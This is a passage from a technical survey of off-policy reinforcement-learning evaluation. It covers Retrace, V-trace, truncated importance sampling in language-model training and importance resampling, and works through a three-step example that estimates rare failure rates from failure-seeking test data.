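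Averaging these first updates is only slightly more efficient than ordinary importance sampling. Reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 600 runs instead of 700, because the update leaves out the first ratio. Replaying the data helps far more. If the evaluator applies the update to one failing run three times, each time moving the estimates by the full Δ, the first action's value goes from 0.0004 to 0 and then to exactly 0.0001. The table now holds the value of each later step, and π's known probabilities connect them.

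This depends on the deterministic environment and on lucky starting values. The failing run contains no safe actions, so their estimates stay at the starting value of 0, which happens to be right. If the table had started at 0.5, the same three passes would have given a failure rate of about 0.5. A learned value function returns a number even for actions that the data never covered.

### Why cutting leaves the answer unchanged

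At Qπ, the error averages 0 after every action. In state RR, for example, Qπ is 1 for the risky action and 0 for the safe one, so both errors are 0. Errors in state values needed a ratio because, at the true values, they average 0 only over π's actions. The trace coefficients depend only on what has happened up to the step in question, so multiplying the errors by them keeps the average at 0. ℛ therefore leaves Qπ unchanged whatever coefficients the evaluator picks.

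The coefficients do determine whether repeated updates reach Qπ. Write e(s, a) for the current error, Q(s, a) − Qπ(s, a). Munos and colleagues rearrange the operator to show that the error after one application is

Eμ[Σₜ γᵗ c₁…cₜ₋₁ Σ_b (π(b | sₜ) − μ(b | sₜ)cₜ(b)) e(sₜ, b)]

where t starts at 1 and cₜ(b) is the coefficient that action b would receive. If every coefficient lies between 0 and the full ratio π/μ, the term in round brackets is never negative. The new error for each state and action is then a weighted sum of old errors, with no negative weights.

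It remains to add up the weights. Summing the bracket over b gives 1 minus the average coefficient, and successive terms of the series largely cancel. The total is

1 − (1 − γ)C, where C = Eμ[1 + γc₁ + γ²c₁c₂ + …]

C is at least 1, so the weights add up to at most γ. Each application of ℛ therefore reduces the largest error in the table to at most γ times its previous size, and repeated applications converge to Qπ for any μ. A constant λ can exceed the full ratio, which makes some weights negative, so the argument fails.

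The theorem requires γ < 1, but a failure rate requires γ = 1. The values in the example still converge because its runs end within three steps. The first pass makes the values at the third step exact, the second pass those at the second step, and the third pass those at the first. The same holds whenever runs have a maximum length and the state records the current step number.

Chen, Maguluri and colleagues (2021) show in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy TD-Learning via Generalized Bellman Operators* that the correction inside each temporal-difference error determines the fixed point, while the trace coefficients affect only variance and speed. Retrace cuts only the ratios in the trace coefficients. V-trace has a different fixed point because it also cuts the ratios in the correction.

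### What cutting costs

The quantity 1 − (1 − γ)C also measures how fast the method converges, with smaller values meaning faster convergence. It equals γ when the coefficients are all 0, so that every update looks only one step ahead. It equals 0 when the coefficients are all 1 and the process never stops, and a single average update then gives the exact answer.

The table below shows how the estimated value of the first risky action changes in the three-step example, again starting from Q = 0 with λ = 1 and no discounting. Each pass applies the average update to every entry of Q.

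| Choice of coefficient | Risky action | Safe action | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | After pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ratio | 0.02 | 1.98 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.24 | 0.0001 |
| Tree-backup | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.000025 | 0.000075 | 0.0001 |
| Retrace | 0.02 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Zero (one step ahead) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 |

Every method reaches the right value. Tree-backup takes longer than Retrace, and with the constant coefficient the estimated probability is −0.24 at one point before it settles. Retrace does as well as the full ratios because it cuts only the ratio of the safe action, and there is nothing to learn after that action.

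It will often lose more than this. In the earlier coin-tossing example, where the two policies choose the same action with probabilities 0.5 and 0.61, Retrace's coefficients average 0.89, so the average trace is about 0.31 after ten steps and 0.003 after fifty. A failure then affects the estimated value of a decision fifty steps earlier almost entirely through the estimates in between, which have to become accurate first.

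### The Atari test and later use

Munos and colleagues designed Retrace for agents that improve while they learn, so their experiment measured game scores. The agents played 60 Atari 2600 games and learned from stored 16-step sequences that older versions of the policy had generated. With λ = 1, Retrace had the best score on 30 games. Tree-backup was best on 15 games according to the paper's text, or 16 according to its appendix. One-step Q-learning was best on 12 and the constant coefficient on 2. The constant coefficient had done well at λ = 0.5 but failed on almost every game at λ = 1.

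The result established Retrace as a practical method in 2016. It is weak evidence about how well Retrace evaluates policies, since an agent can play well with inaccurate values if it ranks the actions correctly.

Researchers still use Retrace in larger systems. *Spectral Bellman Method* (2025), on learning representations of states, recommends it for computing multi-step targets from stored data, because the policies being evaluated differ greatly from the one that collected the data. *Ensemble-MIX* (2025) replaces Tree-backup's coefficient with Retrace's in a system that trains several agents together. Its ratio compares the joint probabilities of all the agents' actions. The formula as printed also includes the first action's ratio. If action values were stored in a table, this would scale down the whole update for that action, slowing learning without changing the fixed point.

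### Divergence with function approximation

A table stores a separate value for each state and action. For camera images or continuous positions, the evaluator has to fit a function instead, and changing its parameters to correct one estimate also changes others. Touati, Bacon and colleagues (2017) showed in *Convergent Tree Backup and Retrace with Function Approximation* that Tree Backup and Retrace can then diverge, even when the function is linear.

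The counterexample has two states. From either state, going left leads to state 1 and going right leads to state 2. The target policy π always goes right, and the behavior policy μ goes each way half the time. A single weight θ determines the estimated value of going right, which is θ in state 1 and 2θ in state 2. A second weight does the same for going left. If all rewards are 0, the true values are 0, and setting both weights to 0 represents them exactly.

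Suppose first that λ = 0. Going right from state 1 gives an error of 2γθ − θ, and going right from state 2 gives 2γθ − 2θ. The learning rule multiplies these errors by 1 and 2, the coefficients of θ in the two estimates, so the combined update to θ is proportional to (6γ − 5)θ. For γ above 5/6, this moves θ away from 0. Under π the agent would spend nearly all its time in state 2, where the update moves θ towards 0, but μ visits both states equally often. Retrace corrects for what happens after the updated action, but not for how often μ visits the state where that action is taken.

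Longer traces counteract the problem, but Retrace limits them by cutting the ratio for going right from 2 to 1. With γ = 0.99, the estimates diverge for every λ from 0 to 1. At λ = 1 and a step size of 0.01, θ grows about ninefold per thousand average updates. With full ratios and λ = 1, the estimates would converge here, but the updates would have the full variance of those ratios.

*Off-policy Learning with Excursion Policies* (He, Rowland and colleagues, 2026) also describes, in general terms, how clipping can cut traces early, so that updates rely more on existing estimates (bootstrapping). Researchers call the combination of bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation the "deadly triad".

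Touati and colleagues also offer a remedy, an algorithm that keeps a second set of weights and uses it to follow the gradient of a measure of distance from the fixed point. They prove that it converges at a rate of 1/k, where k is the number of updates. It converges to Qπ only if the chosen family of functions can represent Qπ. Otherwise it converges to an approximation within that family, which can easily be too inaccurate to estimate the rate of a rare failure. In the three-step example, where values go up to 1, an error of 0.001 in the value of the first risky action would change the estimated failure rate by 0.00001, ten times the true rate.

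An evaluator can therefore use a Q learned this way as an intermediate result. The doubly robust estimator can use it as Q̂ and remain unbiased when applied to fresh runs with full ratios. The learned Q can also help the evaluator choose a μ that fails often.

### How much data the guarantees require

The contraction argument concerns average updates, so the evaluator can't use it to decide how many samples to collect. Chen and colleagues bound that number for values stored in a table, where each update uses the next n steps of one long run of μ. For full ratios, the bound contains the factor ((γρₘₐₓ)ⁿ + 1)², where ρₘₐₓ is the largest ratio. This factor grows exponentially with n once γρₘₐₓ exceeds 1. Retrace's bound has no such factor, but cutting the traces makes Retrace contract more slowly.

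For a process that never stops, with the action probabilities of the three-step example and γ = 0.99, the bound for full ratios is about 40 times Retrace's at n = 10 and about two million times at n = 20, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both bounds are upper limits, so the actual difference may be smaller.

The bounds are less favorable for rare failures. The number of samples grows with 1/ε², where ε is the largest absolute error allowed anywhere in the table. Estimating the first risky action's value of 0.0001 to within 10% requires an ε of 0.00001, which makes 1/ε² alone 10 billion. The bound also grows with the inverse square of how often μ visits the least-visited state and action. By this bound, learning from π's own data would take an impractical number of samples, because π completes a failure only once in a million runs.

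### Traces that depend on the whole past

Once Retrace has cut a trace, later steps cannot raise it, because no coefficient exceeds 1. Suppose an agent takes some first action, and a failure then requires one action that π takes with probability 0.01, followed by nine that it takes with probability 0.99. A vehicle that overlooks a pedestrian once and otherwise drives normally would fit this pattern. If μ takes each of the ten with probability 0.5, the full product of ratios is 0.02 × 1.98⁹, or about 9.4. Retrace cuts the nine ratios above 1 to 1, so the trace stays at 0.02. If the estimate for the first action starts at 0, Retrace's first update averages only 0.00002, about 0.2% of the true value of 0.0091.

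Daley, White and colleagues (2023), in *Trajectory-Aware Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study traces that can depend on everything earlier in the run. They replace the product c₁…cₜ with a general weight βₜ, starting from β₀ = 1, and prove that the updates still converge to Qπ if

βₜ ≤ βₜ₋₁ρₜ

at every step. The trace may grow again after a cut, but never by more than the current ratio. Their own method, Recency-Bounded Importance Sampling, sets βₜ to the smaller of λᵗ and βₜ₋₁ρₜ. With λ = 1, it coincides with a recursive variant of Retrace that Munos and colleagues had suggested without settling whether it converges when the agent also improves its policy. Daley and colleagues proved that it does.

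In the ten-action failure, this trace drops to 0.02 at the rare action, then nearly doubles at each step and returns to 1 after six steps. The first average update is 1/1,024, about 11% of the true value, compared with 0.2% for Retrace. But if the rare action came last, the trace would end at 0.02, as Retrace's does.

Multiplying all the ratios and capping the product at 1 is simpler but unsafe. Suppose the product has reached 2 and the next ratio is 0.6. The new product is 1.2, so the capped trace stays at 1, although the condition allows no more than 0.6. The update then subtracts an estimate that it should add. Daley and colleagues give a case with one state, two actions and γ = 0.94, in which μ chooses evenly and π chooses one action 60% of the time. The updates in this case are not a contraction, so some starting values could make the estimates diverge. The same problem can occur even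 with identical policies if the trace can return from 0 to 1.

They compared four methods on a small grid where one early choice determines which of two paths the agent follows, averaging over 1,000 trials. Their method learned fastest at its best λ, while Retrace's performance fell less than the others' as λ approached 1. The convergence proofs cover expected updates with values stored in a table, so they don't resolve the difficulties with function approximation.

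Other ways of keeping longer traces change what the method estimates. Peng's Q(λ), an older rule that doesn't cut traces, converges to the value of a mixture that follows μ a fraction λ of the time. In the three-step example with λ = 0.7, the mixture fails in 4.4% of runs. He et al. estimate the value of following π for a random number of steps before reverting to μ. If the probability of continuing with π is 0.9 at each step, that policy fails in about 1.3% of runs. Such a bias may be tolerable when an agent is learning to act, but here both estimates are more than 10,000 times too high.

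*MINT* (Han, Cho and colleagues, 2026) keeps Qπ as the fixed point and replaces the shrinking product with a random stopping rule. At each step the trace continues at full strength with probability 1 − min(1, ρ) and otherwise stops permanently, so it tends to continue where the policies disagree, the opposite of Retrace. The paper tests Retrace and the new method by adding each to a standard learning algorithm for simulated robots. With five training runs per task, Retrace matched the new method on one of five tasks and earned lower returns on the other four.

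The stopping rule converges only under further conditions on how much the policies differ, and a failure-seeking μ is designed to differ from π. In the three-step example, the whole error from a failing run would reach the first action 96% of the time. With λ = 1 and an initial estimate of 0, the first update would average 0.24, about 2,400 times the true value, and later passes would have to correct it.

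## V-trace: learning state values with two truncation levels

V-trace learns state values V for a target policy π from data generated by another policy μ, and it caps the importance ratios at two separate levels. Unlike Retrace, it caps the ratio that multiplies each temporal-difference error as well as the trace coefficients, so its fixed point is usually the value of a policy between μ and π. This value is close to that of π when the two policies are nearly the same, but in a test designed to provoke failures, the estimated failure rate can be several times too high.

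### Policy lag in IMPALA

*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) introduced V-trace as part of a system for training game-playing agents on many machines at once. Processes called actors play the game, while a separate learner updates the policy on a graphics processor. Each actor repeatedly copies the learner's latest policy, follows it for a fixed number of steps (100 in most experiments), and sends the learner the states, actions and rewards along with its own action probabilities.

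The learner doesn't wait for the actors, so by the time it processes a recording, its policy may be several updates ahead of the one that chose the actions. This gap is called policy lag. The actor's older policy is μ and the learner's current policy is π.

Espeholt and colleagues accepted the lag for speed. If all the actors must finish a step or a recording before the learner can proceed, the slowest game delays the rest. Without that wait, IMPALA processed 250,000 frames per second, over 30 times as many as the earlier method A3C on a single machine. But a learner that ignored the lag would estimate the values of an outdated policy and use them to adjust the current one. Since the actors send their action probabilities, the learner can compute every importance ratio exactly.

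### The target and its recursive form

V-trace cuts each ratio ρₜ in two ways:

wₜ = min(ρ̄, ρₜ) and cₜ = min(c̄, ρₜ)

The truncation levels ρ̄ and c̄ are constants, with ρ̄ at least as large as c̄. The new estimate for the state at step t is

vₜ = V(sₜ) + wₜδₜ + γcₜwₜ₊₁δₜ₊₁ + γ²cₜcₜ₊₁wₜ₊₂δₜ₊₂ + …

where δ is the ordinary temporal-difference error for state values. Each error has its own weight w, and the product of the coefficients c sets how much of it reaches an earlier state. The product starts with cₜ, whereas Retrace's starts with cₜ₊₁, because V(sₜ) is the value before the agent chooses an action, and so the ratio for that choice counts.

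In practice the learner computes the targets backwards from the end of the recording:

vₜ = V(sₜ) + wₜδₜ + γcₜ(vₜ₊₁ − V(sₜ₊₁))

In a failing run of the three-step example, with γ = 1, both caps at 1 and all estimates starting at 0, the last error is 1 and the other two are 0. The target is 0.02 for state RR, 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 for R, and 0.000008 for the start. The last figure equals the trajectory weight W because no ratio in this run exceeds 1.

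If π and μ are the same and both caps are at least 1, every w and c equals 1. The target is then the observed rewards plus the estimated value of the last state, as in ordinary on-policy learning. Retrace doesn't simplify this way because its errors average over the actions π might take next. This adds a zero-mean random term at every step, as Schmitt, Hessel and Simonyan (2019) point out in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay*. V-trace also needs only one value per state, while Retrace needs one for each action in each state.

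### The actor-critic update

IMPALA is an actor-critic method, meaning that it learns a policy and a value function together and uses the values to judge the policy's actions. (The "actor" in this name is the policy, rather than one of the machines.) The learner moves V(sₜ) towards vₜ by gradient descent on the squared difference. It changes the policy's parameters in the direction

wₜ × ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) × (rₜ + γvₜ₊₁ − V(sₜ))

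The gradient ∇log π points towards parameters that make the recorded action more likely. The last factor estimates the action's advantage, which is how much better it turned out than the average for that state. The update therefore makes the action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Espeholt and colleagues also add a small bonus for keeping the choice of actions random, so that the policy does not converge too early.

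IMPALA estimates the action's value with rₜ + γvₜ₊₁ rather than vₜ because vₜ already contains the weight wₜ. Even if V were exactly at its fixed point, vₜ would average (1 − wₜ)V(sₜ) + wₜQ(sₜ, aₜ) after action aₜ, whereas rₜ + γvₜ₊₁ would average Q(sₜ, aₜ). In the paper's tests, agents played worse when the plain estimate V(sₜ₊₁) replaced vₜ₊₁.

### What each cap controls

The fixed point depends only on ρ̄. V-trace stops changing V(s), on average, when the weighted error has mean 0 under μ:

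Σₐ μ(a | s) min(ρ̄, π(a | s)/μ(a | s)) × (Q(s, a) − V(s)) = 0

Here Q(s, a) is the expected reward for action a plus γ times the value of the next state. Multiplying μ into the minimum turns each weight into min(ρ̄μ(a | s), π(a | s)), so V(s) must be the average of Q(s, a) with these weights. Dividing them by their sum gives the probabilities of a policy:

π_ρ̄(a | s) = min(ρ̄μ(a | s), π(a | s)) / Σ_b min(ρ̄μ(b | s), π(b | s))

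The condition on V is the Bellman equation for this policy, so V-trace learns the values of π_ρ̄. If ρ̄ is at least as large as the largest ratio, no ratio is truncated and π_ρ̄ is π. If ρ̄ is below every ratio, the weights are proportional to μ, so V-trace learns the values of μ.

The other cap, c̄, affects convergence speed and variance but, like Retrace's trace coefficients, does not change the fixed point. A higher c̄ lets more of a later error reach earlier states, so the estimates need fewer updates to converge, but the product of the coefficients also varies more. The weights w are never multiplied together, so raising ρ̄ does not make the variance grow exponentially with the length of the run.

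### The convergence theorem

In an appendix, Espeholt and colleagues prove that average V-trace updates converge. Besides ρ̄ ≥ c̄ and γ < 1, they assume that the capped ratio w has an average under μ of at least some β > 0 in every state. Each average update then reduces the largest error, measured from the values of π_ρ̄, to at most

1 − (1 − γ)β

times its previous size. The proof follows the same lines as Retrace's, but here the weights on the old errors contain the differences wₜ₋₁ − cₜ₋₁wₜ. These are non-negative on average because wₜ₋₁ is at least cₜ₋₁ when ρ̄ ≥ c̄, and wₜ averages at most 1.

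A second theorem covers updates from individual runs, with values stored in a table. The estimates converge to the values of π_ρ̄ with probability 1 if every state appears infinitely often in the data and the step sizes have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares.

The assumption about β is weaker than the support condition. The average of w is the sum of min(ρ̄μ, π) over the actions, which is positive if μ and π share at least one action in that state. If a safety filter keeps μ from taking the risky action in state RR, the safe action alone satisfies the assumption, so V-trace converges, but to a failure rate of 0. Convergence is therefore not evidence that the data covered the failures.

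### The bias in the three-step example

With ρ̄ = 1, the weight is min(0.5, 0.01) = 0.01 for the risky action and min(0.5, 0.99) = 0.5 for the safe one. These sum to 0.51, so π_ρ̄ takes the risky action with probability 0.01/0.51, or about 0.0196. Its failure rate is 0.0196³, or about 7.5 in a million, which is 7.5 times the rate under π. Each risky action is 1/0.51, or about 1.96, times as likely under π_ρ̄ as under π, so a failure that took ten risky actions in a row would be about 840 times as likely.

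The bias comes from the safe actions, whose ratio V-trace cuts from 1.98 to 1. This gives them too little weight and leaves the failing actions with too large a share of the total. The failing actions' own ratios are 0.02, far below the cap, so they are never cut. An evaluator who checked only the failing runs for truncated ratios would find none and might conclude that the cap had not biased the estimate.

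| Truncation level ρ̄ | Probability that π_ρ̄ acts riskily | Learned failures per million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 or less | 0.5 | 125,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.167 | 4,630 |
| 0.5 | 0.038 | 57 |
| 1 | 0.0196 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.013 | 2.3 |
| 1.98 or more | 0.01 | 1 |

More data will not help, and in this case neither will more updates. Starting from estimates of 0, with both caps at 1, the first average update gives exactly one in a million. No estimate is yet large enough for the cut safe actions to matter, and the failing runs have their correct weights. The second update raises the estimate to 2.5 in a million, the third to 3.9, and after ten it is 7.4. (As with Retrace, γ = 1 causes no problem in runs this short.)

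The bias can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose the data come from a cautious policy that takes the risky action with probability 0.001. The action's ratio is now 10, and truncating at ρ̄ = 1 cuts its weight from 0.01 to 0.001. V-trace then evaluates a policy that fails about once in a billion runs, a thousandth of the target policy's rate.

Because μ's probabilities are known in a planned test, the evaluator can find the largest possible ratio and set ρ̄ to that value, leaving c̄ at 1. In the example, this adds almost no noise. Once V(RR) has reached its fixed point, a single run moves its target up or down by about 0.0198 with ρ̄ = 1.98 and about 0.0196 with ρ̄ = 1. Lowering ρ̄ to 1 reduces the noise by only 1% but nearly doubles the learned value of RR. In other problems, the higher cap can add much more noise, because an action that π takes often and μ takes rarely has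 a large ratio.

### Tests on DeepMind Lab

Espeholt and colleagues tested the correction on five tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D game environments. One comparison method, one-step importance sampling, multiplied each policy update by the capped ratio but did not correct the value function. Another made no correction. In half the experiments, the learner drew 50% of each batch from a store of old recordings, which increased the gap between μ and π. The table gives the average score of the three best hyperparameter settings, with both caps at 1.

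| Task | V-trace | One-step | No correction | V-trace, replay | One-step, replay | No correction, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water maze | 46.8 | 51.8 | 40.3 | 47.1 | 54.7 | 35.0 |
| Keys and doors | 32.9 | 35.9 | 29.1 | 35.8 | 34.4 | 21.1 |
| Laser tag | 31.3 | 25.4 | 5.0 | 34.5 | 26.4 | 2.8 |
| Finding goals | 229.2 | 215.8 | 94.9 | 250.8 | 204.8 | 85.0 |
| Collecting fruit | 43.8 | 43.7 | 16.1 | 46.9 | 41.6 | 11.2 |

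Without replay, one-step correction scored higher than V-trace on two tasks. With replay, which made the data older, it scored higher only on the water maze, and V-trace did better on the other four tasks. V-trace was the only method whose score rose with replay on every task. Both corrections were far better than no correction on the last three tasks. A fourth method, which only added a tiny constant to prevent numerical errors, scored lower than both corrections on every task, though it came close on fruit collection.

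Espeholt and colleagues also tried values of 1, 10 and 100 for ρ̄ and found that 1 worked best. For an evaluator, 1 would be the wrong choice in the three-step example, where only 10 and 100 remove the bias. A cap of 1 could still work best in the experiments because they measured how well the agents played, which doesn't require accurate values. Also, when a learner's data are a few updates old, most ratios are near 1, so a cap of 1 changes the evaluated policy only slightly and keeps an occasional very large weight out of the updates. For example, if the learner takes an action 61% of the time and the actor took it 50% of the time, π_ρ̄ takes it 56% of the time.

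### The criticism by Schmitt and colleagues

Schmitt and colleagues wanted agents to learn mostly from stored data, including data from other agents, so they studied large gaps between the policies. They illustrate the bias with two mirror-image policies. If μ goes left 1% of the time and π goes left 99% of the time, then min(μ, π) is 0.01 for both directions. With ρ̄ = 1, even with infinite data, V-trace therefore evaluates a policy that goes each way half the time, which resembles neither μ nor π.

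They also argue that V-trace can push the policy towards the wrong action. In their counterexample, the two actions are worth 2 and 5, μ takes them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and π takes them equally often. The second action's ratio is 5, and the cap reduces its weight from 5 to 1. In effect, this lowers the second action's value from 5 to 1, below the first action's 2, so the policy comes to favour the first action even though it is worse.

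However, Schmitt and colleagues omit the subtraction of V(s) from this counterexample for simplicity. Including it reverses the result. V-trace's fixed point here is 2.5, so the actions have advantages of −0.5 and 2.5. Multiplying these by π's probability and the effect of the cap gives −0.25 and 0.25, so the update makes the better action more likely.

Biased values can still mislead the full method when an agent makes a sequence of decisions. Suppose an agent is trained to find failures and receives a reward of 1 for each. In the three-step example with ρ̄ = 1, V-trace estimates the value of state R as 0.00038 instead of 0.0001. If the agent could choose between entering R and receiving a guaranteed reward of 0.0002, it would favour R based on these estimates, although following π from R is worth only half the guaranteed reward.

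The experiments do support the broader criticism. On DMLab-30, a set of 30 DeepMind Lab tasks, agents that learned only from stored data did much worse than agents that also used fresh data. Schmitt and colleagues prove that a large enough share of fresh data restores the correct ranking of actions when values are stored in a table. The required share depends on the true action values, which the learner does not know, so Schmitt and colleagues chose it by experiment and found that one fresh recording for every seven stored ones was enough for stable learning.

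When several agents shared one store, mixing in fresh data was no longer enough, and the agents did worse than agents without a store. Raising the cap ρ̄ made performance worse. Schmitt and colleagues instead had the learner ignore data from states where the policies differ too much, and stop the trace on reaching such a state. The decision depends only on the state, because rejecting individual actions would introduce a further bias. With this rule, called a trust region, sharing improved performance. On 57 Atari games, agents with a shared store reached a median score of 448% of human performance after 200 million frames.

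To measure how much the policies differ for the trust region, Schmitt and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average under π of the logarithm of the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. They compare π with π_ρ̄ in their text but with μ in their pseudocode. In the three-step example with ρ̄ = 1, the first version gives about 0.003, which looks like near-perfect agreement even though the failure rate is 7.5 times too high. The risky action is so rare that doubling its probability barely affects the average, so an evaluator can't use a small average divergence as evidence that a failure rate is accurate. The second version gives about 0.64, and a strict threshold would reject all the data.

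### Truncated ratios in language-model training

Developers of language models now face the same lag. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, and training makes it more likely to write those that earn high rewards, such as correct answers to maths problems. Each action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the state is the text so far. Long responses take much longer to write than short ones, so many systems run generation and training at the same time. *Laminar* (2025) describes one such system and reports that the responses it trains on are typically fewer than three model versions old. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up while the model writes a response from the lag that builds up while the finished response waits to be used.

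A second source of mismatch is that generation and training usually run on different software, sometimes at different numerical precision, so they can assign different probabilities to a token even with identical parameters. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) corrects for both sources with truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's contribution by min(C, ρ), with C = 2.

This is V-trace's weight w under another name, and *Beyond Precision* (2026) credits the technique to Espeholt and colleagues and to a 2025 paper by Yao and co-workers. It also warns that truncation brings back some of the bias that the ratio was meant to remove. The method does not use the coefficients c because, as *AIS* (2026) explains, it treats each token separately and does not accumulate ratios along the response. Often there is no value target either. GRPO, a popular algorithm, learns no value function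 and compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt.

CISPO, introduced in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), resembles V-trace's policy update even more closely. The usual clipping in GRPO and its predecessor PPO can remove a token from the update once its ratio has moved too far. In the MiniMax experiments, some tokens stopped contributing to the gradient after the first update on each batch for this reason. CISPO caps the token's weight, treats the weight as a constant and keeps the token's gradient, as V-trace does. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) retains this design, with an upper cap and no lower limit except zero. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found little difference in performance across a wide range of caps and recommends CISPO over the two alternatives it tested.

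Weighting each token separately creates a problem when the data are old. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces a late instability in training to low-reward responses whose openings the current model would rarely write. Later tokens in these responses may still have moderate ratios, so they continue to cause large updates. V-trace's policy update has the same problem because it multiplies the gradient by only the current action's ratio.

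Some methods bring the product of ratios back. *Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a trace over N steps, with N setting the compromise between the usual token-by-token objective and the exact policy gradient. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes other methods that cap the product over a whole response. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that capping each response's weight leaves a bias that adding more responses doesn't remove. Its method scales down a group of responses only when their average weight exceeds a cap. Importance weights average 1, so in a large group the average rarely reaches the cap and the bias vanishes.

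Two recent methods also correct the values. In *Align and Filter*, Honari, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the lag present when the learner receives a batch from the lag that builds up as it repeatedly updates on that batch. For the first, they apply V-trace once per batch to estimate advantages for the policy the learner starts the batch with. For the second, they discard data points whose updates would move the policy too far from the one that generated the data. The method handled lag better than PPO on simulated robots, and a version built on GRPO did the same for a language model learning maths.

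The other is an actor-critic method by Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *COPC*. They argue that correcting only the policy update leaves the advantages dependent on how the old policy would have continued the response. Their value target multiplies each temporal-difference error by its own clipped ratio, as V-trace does, but passes errors back with a constant λ in place of the coefficients c. A separate limit removes tokens with extreme ratios from the policy update. When they varied the two limits together, a tighter setting of one generally worked better with a looser setting of the other. V-trace uses ρ̄ in both the value target and the policy update, so the two limits cannot be set independently.

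The method beat the strongest asynchronous alternative by 2.03 percentage points on maths problems and 2.77 on search tasks, and it was still ahead when the data were 64 updates old. Replacing its value target with an uncorrected one lowered the scores on both kinds of task.

Hu and colleagues prove that their target's fixed point, like V-trace's, is the values of an in-between policy. But they clip ratios from below as well as above, which would make the method much worse at estimating rare failures. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, for example, the risky action's ratio in the three-step example would rise from 0.02 to 0.8, and the safe action's would fall from 1.98 to 1.2. The in-between policy would then act riskily 40% of the time and fail in 6.4% of runs, 64,000 times as often as π.

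## Importance resampling: correcting the data before the update

Importance resampling uses the ratios to choose which recorded steps to learn from, instead of multiplying the updates by them. The learner draws a step more often if π is more likely than μ to take the recorded action, then updates its estimates as if π had generated the data. *Importance Resampling for Off-policy Prediction* (Schlegel, Chung and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method for learning state values when both policies are known and fixed. It does not clip the ratios, so it does not have V-trace's bias. Its updates are often less noisy than updates multiplied by the ratios, but they tend to be noisier when μ is designed to fail often and π rarely fails.

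### Drawing twice

Importance resampling comes from statistics, where it has been known since the 1980s as sampling-importance-resampling. It turns samples from one distribution into approximate samples from another. The analyst draws n samples from a proposal distribution p, gives each sample x the weight q(x)/p(x), where q is the distribution of interest, and then draws again from the n samples with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights. As n grows, the distribution of the new draws converges to q, provided that p(x) > 0 wherever q(x) > 0.

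In reinforcement learning, the first set of samples is a replay buffer, a store of past transitions that the learner reuses. A transition consists of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Schlegel and colleagues assume that the buffer holds the latest n transitions from μ. For each update, the learner draws a mini-batch of k transitions, choosing transition i with probability ρᵢ/(ρ₁ + … + ρₙ), and averages their ordinary temporal-difference updates:

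X = (1/k) Σⱼ Δⱼ

The sum runs over the drawn transitions, and Δ is the update from a single one. If the values are in a table, Δ is the temporal-difference error δ, applied to the entry for the transition's first state. The bias-corrected version multiplies the same average by m, the mean ratio in the buffer:

X_BC = (m/k) Σⱼ Δⱼ, where m = (ρ₁ + … + ρₙ)/n

### Where the bias comes from

For a given buffer, the expected value of each draw is ΣρᵢΔᵢ/Σρᵢ, the weighted importance sampling estimate computed from the whole buffer. Plain resampling therefore has the same bias, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Multiplying by m, the mean of the ρᵢ in the buffer, cancels the sum in the denominator and leaves (1/n)ΣρᵢΔᵢ, the ordinary importance sampling estimate, which is unbiased.

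To see the difference, suppose the buffer holds a single transition from state RR in the three-step example, and all estimates are 0. The learner has to draw that transition whatever its ratio. Half the time the action is risky and the update is 1, and otherwise the update is 0, so the plain update averages 0.5, whereas the average under π is 0.01. The bias-corrected version multiplies the update by 0.02 after a risky action and by 1.98 after a safe one, so its average is 0.5 × 0.02 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.98 × 0 = 0.01. With a hundred transitions from RR in the buffer, the plain update is only about 2% too high on average, and Schlegel and colleagues expect the two versions to be nearly identical for buffers of reasonable size.

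Both versions are consistent as the buffer grows, but in practice the buffer usually has a fixed length and discards its oldest transitions. Schlegel and colleagues prove that with such a buffer, the bias-corrected update, averaged over time, still converges to π's average update, whereas the plain update keeps a bias that depends on the buffer's length.

These theorems describe the average update for a given set of estimates, not the values the learner ends up with. If the buffer stays fixed, multiplying every update by the same m changes only the step size, so plain resampling, bias-corrected resampling and multiplying by the ratios all have the same fixed point. An evaluator who replays one fixed set of test data can therefore choose between them on noise and speed alone.

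### The three-step example

The ratio for a single action corrects for how often μ took that action in a state, but not for how often μ reached the state. The resampled data therefore look as if π had taken one step from each state μ visited. This is useful for rare failures because μ reaches the dangerous states far more often than π does.

The table shows how common each step towards a failure is in the three-step example, as a share of all transitions.

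| Risky action taken from | In the buffer | Among resampled draws | In π's own runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 in 6 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 300 |
| R | 1 in 12 | 1 in 600 | 1 in 30,000 |
| RR (completes the failure) | 1 in 24 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 3 million |

One in 8 of μ's runs fails, and each run has three transitions, so 1 in 24 transitions completes a failure. These transitions have a ratio of 0.02, and the average ratio is 1, so they make up 1 in 1,200 of the resampled draws. They would make up only 1 in 3 million of π's transitions, because π rarely reaches RR. Transitions from RR make up 1 in 12 of both the buffer and the resampled draws, but only 1 in 30,000 of π's transitions.

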